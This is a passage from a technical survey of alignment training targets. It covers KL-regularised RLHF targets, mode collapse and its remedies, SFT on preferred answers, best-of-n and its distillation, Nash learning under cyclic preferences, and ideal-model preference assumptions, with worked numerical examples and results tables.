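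The proposition depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Suppose the anchor gives two answers, P and Q, equally often. Answer S beats P with probability 0.99 and Q with probability 0.40, while answer T beats each with probability 0.75. T has the higher average preference (0.75 against 0.695), but S has the higher average logit (2.09 against 1.10). The best answer therefore depends on whether h is the identity or the logit, and lowering β increases the disagreement between the two targets.

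### The target as a Bayesian posterior

The product of a reference probability and an exponential weight has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence about each answer, and the target as the posterior. For example, if a text's reward is the log-probability that it is inoffensive, the target at β = 1 is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

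One can also sample from such a posterior without training. In the three-answer example, subtracting log 13.5 from every reward leaves the target unchanged and turns the weights into acceptance probabilities of 1 for A, 1/9 for B and 1/13.5 for C. Drawing answers from the reference model and keeping them at those rates produces the target (0.54, 0.30, 0.16), but discards more than four answers in five. Reducing β to 0.1 raises each acceptance probability to the tenth power, as if the same evidence had been observed ten times independently.

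Maximising reward without a penalty produces a model that repeats its best answer, even if the reward is perfect and the model has explored every possibility. Methods that minimise a divergence from a target without reinforcement learning give results comparable to RLHF's. From this, Korbak and colleagues infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches the target, and that choosing a target and approximating it are separate problems. Zhang and Ranganath separate these problems in the same way in their first two questions.

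Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading gives little help with choosing β. They also mention an experimental finding they could not explain: reward during RLHF training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The exponential targets have this property if rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is s, the target's average reward is s²/β higher than the reference model's and its divergence is s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. This is at best a partial explanation, because training need not pass through the targets for successive values of β.

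Many developers limit divergence without an explicit penalty, for example by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result covers such cases but still treats the Bayesian picture as a useful guide to them. The final stage of Olmo 3 has no KL penalty, so the result doesn't apply to it.

### How many good answers the target keeps

Many prompts have several good answers, and users may want a model that can produce all of them. A model has undergone mode collapse when it gives only one kind of answer to such a prompt. Most explanations attribute mode collapse to the training process. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) instead examines whether the target itself contains several kinds of answer.

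Their main tool is the ratio between two answers' probabilities under the target. Z cancels, leaving

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β,

where R is any reward. When two answers are equally likely under the reference model, only the second term remains, and a small gap in reward can have an enormous effect. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the better answer becomes e^100 times as likely as the other. That is more than 10^43, so the target in effect contains one answer.

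When two answers have equal rewards, the second term vanishes and the target keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model at every β. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1 and every incorrect answer earns 0. With β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000, so if the reference model is right 1 per cent of the time, the target is right 99.6 per cent of the time. But if one correct solution is a hundred times rarer than another under the reference model, it is still a hundred times rarer under the target.

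When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer is more common. The two are equally likely when

β = ( R(y₂) − R(y₁) ) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) ).

In the three-answer example with the logit, this gives β = 1.37 for A and B. Above that value the target favours B, which the reference model produces more often, and below it the target favours A. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a small simulated model with two groups of good answers. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the other a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at about β = 0.132, and the switch in the trained model occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. At β = 0.01 the target would make the second group about ten billion times as likely as the first.

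#### The type of penalty

A common view holds that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", so a forward KL penalty should preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues found that this intuition does not carry over reliably. With a penalty of β times KL(π_ref ‖ π), the optimum belongs to a different family:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) ),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference model can produce at least one of the highest-reward answers.) Answers with equal rewards again keep their original ratio, and a small β again concentrates the target on the highest reward.

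The forward KL target is much less concentrated, however. In the three-answer example, with the Bradley-Terry rewards and β = 0.1, it is about (0.962, 0.023, 0.015), while the reverse KL target at the same β gives B a probability of about one in a billion. Both targets put most of their probability on A, but only the forward KL target would still produce B and C occasionally.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) defends the older view and attributes collapse to the reverse KL that most methods minimise. The two accounts apply to different situations. A sufficiently flexible model that fully minimises either divergence reaches the same target, so the choice of divergence cannot affect the result. When training stops before reaching that minimum, the choice can matter a great deal, because the reverse KL penalises a model only slightly for dropping an answer altogether.

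The shape of the target cannot explain every observed collapse. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that models trained with 0/1 rewards and a KL penalty still lose variety among their correct answers. The target for that objective keeps correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model. This explains why rare correct answers stay rare, but if common ones disappear, the model has moved away from its target. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggests that this may happen because variance accumulates over a long training run and gradually degrades the target itself.

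### Changing the reward to keep more answers

If the target is the problem, a developer can choose another. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and MARA picks out z, the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards. Every good answer y gets the new reward

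R(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

Good answers get a larger bonus the rarer they are under the reference model. When the reward includes this bonus, π_ref(y) cancels in the exponential target, so every good answer has the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β). In practice, the algorithm selects z from each batch of sampled answers. If there is no natural threshold, it can set one at an upper percentile of the batch's rewards.

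Equal weights can lower the win rate when some good answers are better than others. Suppose a developer sets the threshold in the three-answer example so that A and B both count as good. At β = 1, z is B, and the target becomes (0.395, 0.395, 0.211). A is now no more likely than B, although judges prefer A to B nine times out of ten, and the win rate falls from 0.686 to 0.627. MARA therefore suits tasks in which answers above the threshold are interchangeable.

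In the clearest test, GX-Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which was already more likely under the original model. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format.

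Results on open-ended prompts were more mixed. These experiments compared MARA with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, training Qwen3-1.7B with one reward model and evaluating it with another.

| Method | Reward from the second model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
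| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds of answer. The reverse KL version's advantage in distinct answers is therefore within the noise, while the forward KL version's advantage is about twice the standard error of the difference. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that the model had before training.

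The third test used models that propose drug molecules. The aim was to find many different good candidates with a limited number of evaluations. MARA increased the average number of unique high-reward molecules by 4 to 12 per cent across two tasks and two thresholds. Broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

MARA also gives equal weight to individual texts rather than to kinds of answer. If one solution has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first is a hundred times as likely as the second.

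### Is expected return itself the cause?

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) work with outcomes instead of texts. An outcome might be the final answer to a problem, which many different texts can reach. They argue that maximising average reward leads to collapse even when several outcomes are equally good, because outcomes that occur more often receive larger updates.

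Their theorem considers a model that chooses directly among outcomes. Each outcome i has a probability p_i and an adjustable score (a logit) that determines it, and training follows the gradient of average reward. Let a_i be the outcome's advantage, its reward minus the model's current average reward. Then

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one increases its lead over the other. Sinha and colleagues conclude that this lead grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable.

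The equation is correct, but it does not support such a strong conclusion. As the model makes fewer mistakes, its average reward approaches the maximum and the advantages of the good outcomes shrink towards zero, which slows the drift. For example, suppose an incorrect outcome starts with a probability of 10 per cent and two correct outcomes split the rest 60 to 40. By the time the error rate has fallen to 0.1 per cent, the equation gives a split of about 83 to 17. This is a serious loss of balance, but it happens gradually. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities do not change.

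The drift also depends on the update rule. The factors p_i and p_j appear because the model takes ordinary gradient steps on its logits. Natural gradient methods, which in this setting change each logit in proportion to its advantage, maximize the same objective but keep equally rewarded outcomes in their original ratio. Average reward alone therefore doesn't determine which of several equally good outcomes the model keeps producing. The theorem's proof also omits the KL penalty. Adding the penalty removes this ambiguity because it makes π* the only optimum.

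As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, treating that probability as a constant when they compute the gradient. They call this inverse probability scaling. The frequency advantage then cancels, and training settles at

p_i = r_i / Σ_k r_k.

This target is proportional to the reward instead of exponential in it, and it does not use the reference model. It also requires nonnegative rewards with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry rewards lack. In the three-answer example, the rewards 2.603, 0.405 and 0 give a target of (0.865, 0.135, 0). Adding 1 to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged but changes the target to (0.600, 0.234, 0.166). Preference data alone therefore cannot determine the target, so the method suits rewards such as correctness better than rewards fitted to comparisons.

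In experiments, Sinha and colleagues estimated each outcome's probability from its share of a group of sampled answers. They trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions, and measured the percentage of valid solutions the trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
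| Boolean expressions | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, although the causal-graph result varied from 17.6 to 43.9 per cent depending on the group size and the limit on the scaling. The molecule results are harder to interpret. On one task the standard method, REINVENT, found an average of one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations, while the scaled version found 1,478. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments on a task with the same name and threshold, REINVENT found its first hundred in about 1,400 evaluations. The two set-ups evidently differ, and an unusually weak baseline may explain much of the gain that Sinha and colleagues report.

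Scaling by outcome avoids MARA's difficulty with multiple wordings, but only if a program can detect when two texts reach the same outcome. For an open-ended request such as an essay, all the texts in a group of sixteen would normally differ. Each would have an estimated probability of one sixteenth, so every reward would grow by the same factor and the correction would not help preserve variety.

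## Targets set by filtering, by a game or by the preferences themselves

The exponential targets come from maximising a score while penalising divergence from the reference model. Other methods set their targets differently. SFT on preferred answers filters the reference model's outputs and trains the model to imitate those that remain. Nash learning trains a model against an opponent that also improves. A 2025 proposal assumes that the preferences already describe an ideal model, which training should recover.

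### Fine-tuning on preferred answers

Suppose that both answers in each pair are independent draws from the reference model. Let q(y) be the average preference of y with the reference model as anchor, which is the probability that y wins its comparison. SFT keeps the winners, and by Bayes' rule a kept answer has the distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) q(y) / ½ = 2 π_ref(y) q(y).

The ½ is the overall chance that an answer wins. It takes this value because the two answers have the same source.

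SFT then maximises the average log-probability of the kept answers. With unlimited data, its loss is

−E_{y∼π*}[ log π_θ(y) ] = KL(π* ‖ π_θ) + H(π*),

where H(π*), the entropy of the target, does not depend on the trained model. Maximum likelihood therefore minimises the forward KL to this target.

How much better than the reference model is the target? Theorem 5.1 of Zhang and Ranganath gives an exact answer. The target's win rate is the average of q over the target's own answers. Written as an average over the reference model's answers, whose mean q is ½, this is

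Σ_y π*(y) q(y) = 2 E[q²] = 2 ( ¼ + Var(q) ) = 0.5 + 2 Var(q).

With many prompts, the variance is the average of the variances within each prompt. If the reference model's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, SFT on the preferred ones yields almost no improvement on that prompt.

In the three-answer example, doubling each reference probability and multiplying by the average preference gives a target of (0.174, 0.500, 0.326) for A, B and C. The variance of the average preference is 0.1 × 0.372² + 0.4 × 0.093² = 0.0173, so the win rate should be 0.535, and computing it directly from the target gives the same number. Always answering A would give a win rate of 0.872.

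Zhang and Ranganath prove that the SFT target's win rate stays below 1 whenever the reference model can produce at least three answers. A counting argument lowers this limit to 2/3. If we draw three answers from the reference model and judges compare every pair, the winner between the first two is a draw from the SFT target, and the target's win rate is the chance that this winner also beats the third. The winner must therefore beat both other answers. At most one of the three can do so, and it is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it exists and is among the first two is at most 2/3. This limit holds however good the reference model's best answers are. SFT has no β that a developer could lower to exceed it, which is why SFT lacks win rate consistency.

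The formula changes if the answers come from two different models and the developer trains only on the first model's winning answers. If the first model beats the second with probability w, training raises the win rate over the second model from w to w + Var(q)/w. Here q now uses the second model as anchor, and the variance is over the first model's answers.

#### Stricter filters

Developers can keep answers by other rules, such as keeping only clear wins. Let k(y) be the probability that a rule keeps answer y, averaged over opponents and labels. The target is then proportional to π_ref(y) k(y), and Theorem 5.2 gives its win rate over the reference model:

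0.5 + Cov(k, q) / E[k].

SFT on preferred answers is the case k = q, with E[k] = ½. A rule does better if it keeps fewer answers without weakening the link between being kept and being preferred. In the three-answer example, suppose a developer keeps a winner only if judges prefer it with probability above 0.85. Only A's wins over B and C qualify, so the target puts all its probability on A and reaches the maximum of 0.872. But then only 16 per cent of the pairs yield a training example.

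The rule also depends on the preference probabilities, which cannot be determined from a single label per pair. A stricter filter therefore usually requires estimating the preference classifier, which ordinary SFT avoids.

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers should collect answers of more varied quality before filtering. They suggest this explains the success of a 2023 method that generated a larger and more varied pool of examples than the model's own answers and then fine-tuned on a selected subset.

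### Best-of-n sampling

Comparing more than two answers filters harder. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This requires no training, but each reply takes n times as much computation to produce.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, analysed the resulting distribution under two simplifying assumptions. The answer with the higher reward always wins a comparison, and there are so many possible answers that no two draws tie. Let Q(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score below y. For y to be selected, the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, and y could be any of the n draws, so

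π_n(y) = n Q(y)^(n−1) π_ref(y).

When preferences are this clear-cut, Q(y) is the average preference. Setting n = 2 gives 2Q(y)π_ref(y), the target of SFT on preferred answers. A larger n raises the average preference to a higher power.

Under the reference model, Q is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, Q has density n u^(n−1) and mean n/(n + 1), which is the win rate. The average of log Q is then −1/n, so the KL divergence from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n. Neither the win rate nor the KL divergence depends on the prompt or the reward model.

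Gui and colleagues then found that the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(c Q(y)), where c sets the divergence. This is the exponential target with h as the identity and β = 1/c. The table compares it with best-of-n at equal divergence. The last column gives the RLHF target when rewards under the reference model are normally distributed.

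| n | KL divergence | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate | Win rate of RLHF target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 0.670 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.787 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.864 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.912 |

Best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the optimal win rate at every n, and the gap soon vanishes as n grows. The RLHF target maximises average reward instead, so its win rate falls behind as the divergence grows. With normally distributed rewards, it raises the average reward by 1.92 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16 at the same divergence.

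These figures depend on clear-cut preferences, which the judges in the three-answer example don't have. If a perfect reward model picks the best of four answers in that example, the probabilities of A, B and C are (0.344, 0.631, 0.026), with a KL divergence of 0.50 and a win rate of 0.626. An RLHF target with the same divergence has a win rate of 0.666. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it nearly eliminates C in favour of B, although judges prefer B to C only 60 per cent of the time. The RLHF target also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, and it moves more probability to A. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal only if a small lead in reward is as decisive to the judges as a large one.

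The KL formula is also only an upper bound when answers can repeat, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) points out. In one of its examples, the divergence levels off at log 2 and the win rate at 0.75 as n grows. Two equally likely answers, one of which always wins, produce these values. At n = 128 the formula gives a divergence above 3.8, so a developer who relied on it would greatly overestimate how far the model had moved.

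#### Best-of-n as a form of RLHF

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived the exact distribution for a model with a finite number of answers. Write p_≤(y) for the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores no higher than y, and p_<(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · p_≤(y)^(n−1) · Σ_{i=1}^{n} ( p_<(y) / p_≤(y) )^(i−1).

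The sum corrects for drawing the same answer more than once and always lies between 1 and n. Apart from this correction, the formula matches the RLHF target with log p_≤(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), so choosing n is equivalent to choosing the strength of a KL penalty.

This reward resembles the log version of win rate, but best-of-n takes the logarithm of the average preference probability, whereas the log version averages the logarithms. When preferences are clear-cut, the log version is minus infinity for any answer that can lose, while the best-of-n reward is finite.

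The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the reward penalises very bad answers heavily but differs little between good and excellent ones. The reward also depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, so rescaling the model's scores has no effect. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two features make the method harder to exploit through the reward model's errors, though errors in the ranking would still distort training.

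One can also approximate best-of-n with the raw reward in the exponent. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) obtains a β that falls roughly as σ/√(2 log n), where σ is the spread of the rewards. By this approximation, halving β means raising n to the fourth power, so moving further from the reference model soon requires many more samples.

#### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

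Distillation removes the extra cost at the time of use by training a model to give in one attempt what best-of-n would select. The target is the same, and methods differ in how they approach it. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* minimises the reverse KL. Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains on both the best and the worst of n answers. The formula for π_n determines how far apart these should end up. On average, log(π_n/π_ref) should be higher for the best answer than for the worst by

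(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 18.15 when n = 8. In an experiment with n = 8 on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, BoNBoN achieved a much higher win rate than other training methods at a similar change in answer length.

BOND minimises a weighted average of the forward and reverse KL, known as the Jeffreys divergence. The forward part is SFT on best-of-n samples, and the reverse part is reinforcement learning with the reward log p_≤(y). Sessa and colleagues tested three weightings on a news summarisation task with n = 8. Equal weights reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone left the other higher. Training on forward KL alone also produced lower reward.

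Training with a large n takes a lot of compute, so Sessa and colleagues apply a small n repeatedly. The best of two draws from a best-of-2 distribution is the best of four original draws, and ten such rounds give best-of-1,024. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, uses two samples from an anchor that slowly follows the trained model. An answer receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both samples and 0 otherwise. An answer of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(log 16)/4 = log ½, which equals log p_≤ for that answer.

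Google used J-BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. The reward in this comparison came from the reward model used in training, so the result doesn't show how far either method exploited that model's errors. J-BOND lets developers avoid fixing the penalty strength β in advance, but only because its target keeps moving. With enough rounds the target would always give the top-scoring answer, so developers have to decide when to stop training instead of choosing β.

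### Nash learning and cyclic preferences

Repeating best-of-n works because a reward puts all the answers in a single order. A group of judges may have no such order, even if each judge does. Suppose a third of the judges rank three answers K > L > M, a third rank them L > M > K, and a third rank them M > K > L. Two thirds of the judges then prefer K to L, two thirds prefer L to M, and two thirds prefer M to K, which is a cycle that no reward function can represent.

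Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no reward function. Its target is an equilibrium between the model and its anchor, where neither side can raise its win rate by changing its answers. The two win rates add up to 1, and each is linear in that side's own distribution over answers, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium for any finite set of answers and any preference probabilities. Because the game is symmetric, a model at equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons against every opponent.

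A less symmetrical cycle makes the calculation more informative. Let K beat L with probability 0.8, L beat M with probability 0.7 and M beat K with probability 0.6. A model that always gives one answer loses to a model that always gives the answer that beats it. At equilibrium the three answers must all do equally well, which requires

- 0.3 π(L) = 0.1 π(M), so that K wins exactly half its comparisons
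- 0.3 π(K) = 0.2 π(M), so that L does too.

The solution gives K, L and M probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. M is the most common answer because only M beats K, which is strong against everything else.

RLHF instead fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the same preferences. If the data compare the three answers equally often, K gets the highest reward because its average preference is 0.567, compared with 0.467 for each of the other two. Without a KL penalty, RLHF would then train the model to always answer K, which loses to M 60 per cent of the time.

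Repeated SFT on preferred answers does not find the equilibrium either, even if the latest model supplies fresh pairs in each round. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by 2q(y). In this cycle the equilibrium ties with every opponent, so 2q(y) averages 1 over answers drawn from the equilibrium. Unless the model is already at equilibrium, the average of log 2q(y) is then below zero, so the forward KL from the equilibrium to the model grows with every round as the model cycles through the three answers.

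#### The effect of a KL penalty

In practice, Nash learning also penalises each side for moving away from the reference model. The best reply to a fixed anchor is then the exponential target with h as the identity. At equilibrium the anchor is the model itself, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π*) / β ),

where p(y ≻ π*) is the probability that y beats a random answer from π*. The target appears on both sides, so one has to solve for it numerically. With a reference model that gives K, L and M equally often, the solutions are:

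| β | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.367 |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 |
| no penalty | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

With a strong penalty, the target stays near the reference model but gives more probability to K, which does best against that model. As the penalty weakens, the opponent answers K more often, and M becomes the better reply. The most common answer can therefore change with β, even though the reference model gives all the answers equal probability.

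The penalty also weakens the guarantee. Since π* is the best reply to itself, any rival model π satisfies

p(π ≻ π*) ≤ ½ + β [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ].

A policy still cannot beat π* more than half the time if it is no further from the reference model than π* is, but a policy that is further away can. In the example with β = 0.1, a policy that always answers K beats π* 52 per cent of the time.

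#### What an equilibrium guarantees

If some answer beats every other answer more than half the time, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that answer. Under Bradley-Terry, a unique best answer always meets this condition, so Nash learning and RLHF then differ only because of the KL penalty and estimation errors. Nash learning is most useful when preferences among the best answers form a cycle.

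Gölz and colleagues proved a guarantee on average utility for Nash learning, which holds because the learned policy wins at least half of all comparisons. However, Brodkey and colleagues' coffee ratings show that winning this often does not protect every group of people.

Zhang and Ranganath question whether the game should use plain win rate. With the logit in place of the identity, the two sides' scores still add up to a constant, and the equilibrium in the example shifts slightly to (0.321, 0.154, 0.525). With the logarithm, they do not, because a lopsided comparison lowers the weaker side's score far more than it raises the stronger side's. Zhang and Ranganath regard this as a reasonable option, since meeting people's preferences need not be a contest in which one model's gain is another's loss. However, the minimax argument fails for such games, so their equilibria have no guarantee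 against every opponent.

### Preferences that come from an ideal model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025), a different paper from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, works in the opposite direction. It begins by assuming that an ideal model π* exists and that its probabilities generate the preferences:

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = π*(y|x)^γ / ( π*(y|x)^γ + π*(y′|x)^γ ).

The exponent γ controls how strongly judges respond to differences in probability. If π* gives one answer twice the probability of another, judges prefer the more probable answer at odds of 2^γ to 1, which is a probability of 0.67 when γ = 1 and 0.59 when γ = 0.5. Alignment then becomes the statistical problem of estimating the unknown distribution π* from comparisons.

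The formula is a Bradley-Terry model with reward γ log π*(y|x). Solving for the target gives π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/γ), which is the RLHF target with γ in place of β and without the reference model. In the three-answer example with γ = 1, the target is (0.844, 0.094, 0.063), compared with (0.54, 0.30, 0.16) for RLHF at β = 1. A's low probability under the reference model no longer reduces its target probability.

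#### Three losses

*Beyond RLHF* derives three training methods from the assumption. Each adds a penalty of β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) in practice.

Preference maximum likelihood fits the formula directly to the labels. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, the loss is

−log σ( γ log( π_θ(y) / π_θ(y′) ) ).

This is DPO's loss without the reference probabilities, which enter only through the separate penalty.

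Preference distillation first fits a reward model r̂. It then trains the language model to minimize the KL divergence between σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) and the language model's implied preference probability for each pair. The language model learns from an estimated probability instead of a single noisy label.

Reverse KL minimisation also uses a reward model but trains on the language model's own answers. Its loss is

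−E[ r̂(y) ] − γ H(π_θ) + β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Without the entropy term γH(π_θ), this is exactly RLHF. *Beyond RLHF* presents the term as a correction to a dilemma. With a fixed β, the RLHF target keeps its dependence on the reference model however much data developers collect. If β shrinks towards zero as the data grow, the target collapses onto the highest-reward answers. With the entropy term, the minimum is at

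π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+γ)) exp( r̂(y)/(β+γ) ),

so lowering β gradually removes the reference model and leaves exp(r̂(y)/γ), which still includes many answers. In the three-answer example with β = γ = 0.5, the target is (0.716, 0.178, 0.106). The exponent on the reference probability flattens the reference model, which helps answers that it rarely produces.

Whether collapse is a fault depends on the aim. Always answering A has the highest win rate in the example, 0.872, while the ideal model with γ = 1 scores 0.808. The entropy term corrects RLHF only for someone who believes the preferences come from a varied ideal model, or who wants variety for its own sake.

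#### The convergence guarantees

For all three methods without the KL penalty, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the forward KL from π* to the trained model falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound for preference maximum likelihood is

E_x[ KL(π* ‖ π̂) ] ≲ (C/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here π̂ is the fitted model and |Π| is the number of candidate models. C measures how well the compared answers cover those that π* would give. Preference distillation has the same bound.

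The proof first shows that maximum likelihood estimates the preference probabilities with a squared error of order 1/n, and converts this into a squared error in log-probabilities. It then uses the fact that the KL divergence between nearby distributions is roughly proportional to their squared difference in log-probability. Earlier work bounded the divergence by the square root of this squared difference, which would give the slower rate of 1/√n.

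For reverse KL minimisation, C multiplies only the term for the reward model, which may come from a much smaller set of candidates than the language model does. *Beyond RLHF* presents this as the first theoretical explanation for why RLHF usually outperforms DPO. The explanation is suggestive, but the theorems only give upper limits on the error of modified versions of the two methods, and the method with the smaller upper limit may still have the larger error. The theorem for reverse KL also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which reinforcement learning often doesn't.

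The constants hidden in the bounds are enormous. They depend on R, the maximum allowed difference between an answer's log-probability and the average for its prompt. In the proof for preference maximum likelihood, the factor in front of C log(|Π|/δ)/n grows roughly as 2e^((8+4γ)R)/γ². With R = 10 and γ = 0.5, this factor exceeds 10^44, and the log-probabilities of paragraph-long texts can easily differ by more than 10. The theorems therefore establish that the methods converge, but the bounds are too loose to estimate how many comparisons a developer needs.

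#### What the assumption costs

Because the preference model is a Bradley-Terry model, it rules out cycles. It also ties a response's quality to its frequency, which Bradley-Terry does not require. Suppose the ideal model sometimes replies with a sentence whose log-probability is −20, and sometimes with a particular paragraph whose log-probability is −150. Even at γ = 0.05, judges would have to prefer the sentence at odds of e^6.5, or 665 to 1. Any one long text is improbable because there are so many ways to write it, but that gives people no reason to dislike it. In the RLHF target, the reference model's probability accounts for these differences in probability, so the reward can depend on quality alone.

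Comparisons cannot determine γ either. For any Bradley-Terry rewards and any γ, the distribution proportional to exp(r(y)/γ) reproduces the preferences exactly. With γ = 0.5 instead of 1, the ideal model in the three-answer example would be (0.982, 0.012, 0.005), and the judges' preferences would be the same. The methods converge to the ideal model for the γ the developer chooses, so γ determines how varied the target is, much as β does in RLHF.

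#### Results on summarisation

*Beyond RLHF* compares each method with the most similar existing one on a standard task, summarising Reddit posts. It compares preference distillation with REBEL, which fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward with a squared loss. The win rates are against human-written summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

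| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 ± 1.0 | 55.6 ± 0.5 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1 ± 1.4 | 59.0 ± 0.7 |
| REBEL | 71.0 ± 1.3 | 82.5 ± 0.9 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 83.9 ± 0.6 |
| RLHF | 72.0 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse KL minimisation | 73.0 ± 0.9 | 84.0 ± 1.0 |

The new method wins in every pairing, but by only 1 to 3.4 percentage points. The two methods without a reward model and the four with one differ by more than 20 points. Those four also train on fresh answers from the model, and they took about two and a half days on four processors, compared with three hours for DPO and six for preference maximum likelihood.

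The small gains cannot be credited to the assumption alone, because preference maximum likelihood differs from DPO in two ways. It drops the reference probabilities from the loss, and it adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh answers. The penalty probably explains why the trained 6.9B model had a KL divergence of 24 from the reference model, compared with 54 for DPO. Best-of-n would need about 70 billion samples per prompt to reach 24. The same two differences affect a general chat test, in which preference maximum likelihood raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark to 53.2 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent for DPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same.

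## How reinforcement learning approximates its target

RLHF's penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the reverse KL from the trained model to the exponential target, so any improvement in the objective brings the model closer to that target. But the objective is a sum over every possible text, which no algorithm can compute, so training relies on estimates from a few sampled answers per prompt. Depending on how developers build these estimates, training may approach the target slowly or settle on a different distribution.

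### One update

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) [ r(y) − β log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = E_{y∼π_θ} [ ( r(y) − β log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) ) ∇log π_θ(y) ].

Differentiating the π_θ inside the logarithm gives a term proportional to E[∇log π_θ(y)]. This average is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, so it is zero because that sum is always 1.

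An update estimates ∇J in five steps:

1. The current model writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), from the score.
4. It subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the model's usual score on that prompt. The result is the answer's advantage.
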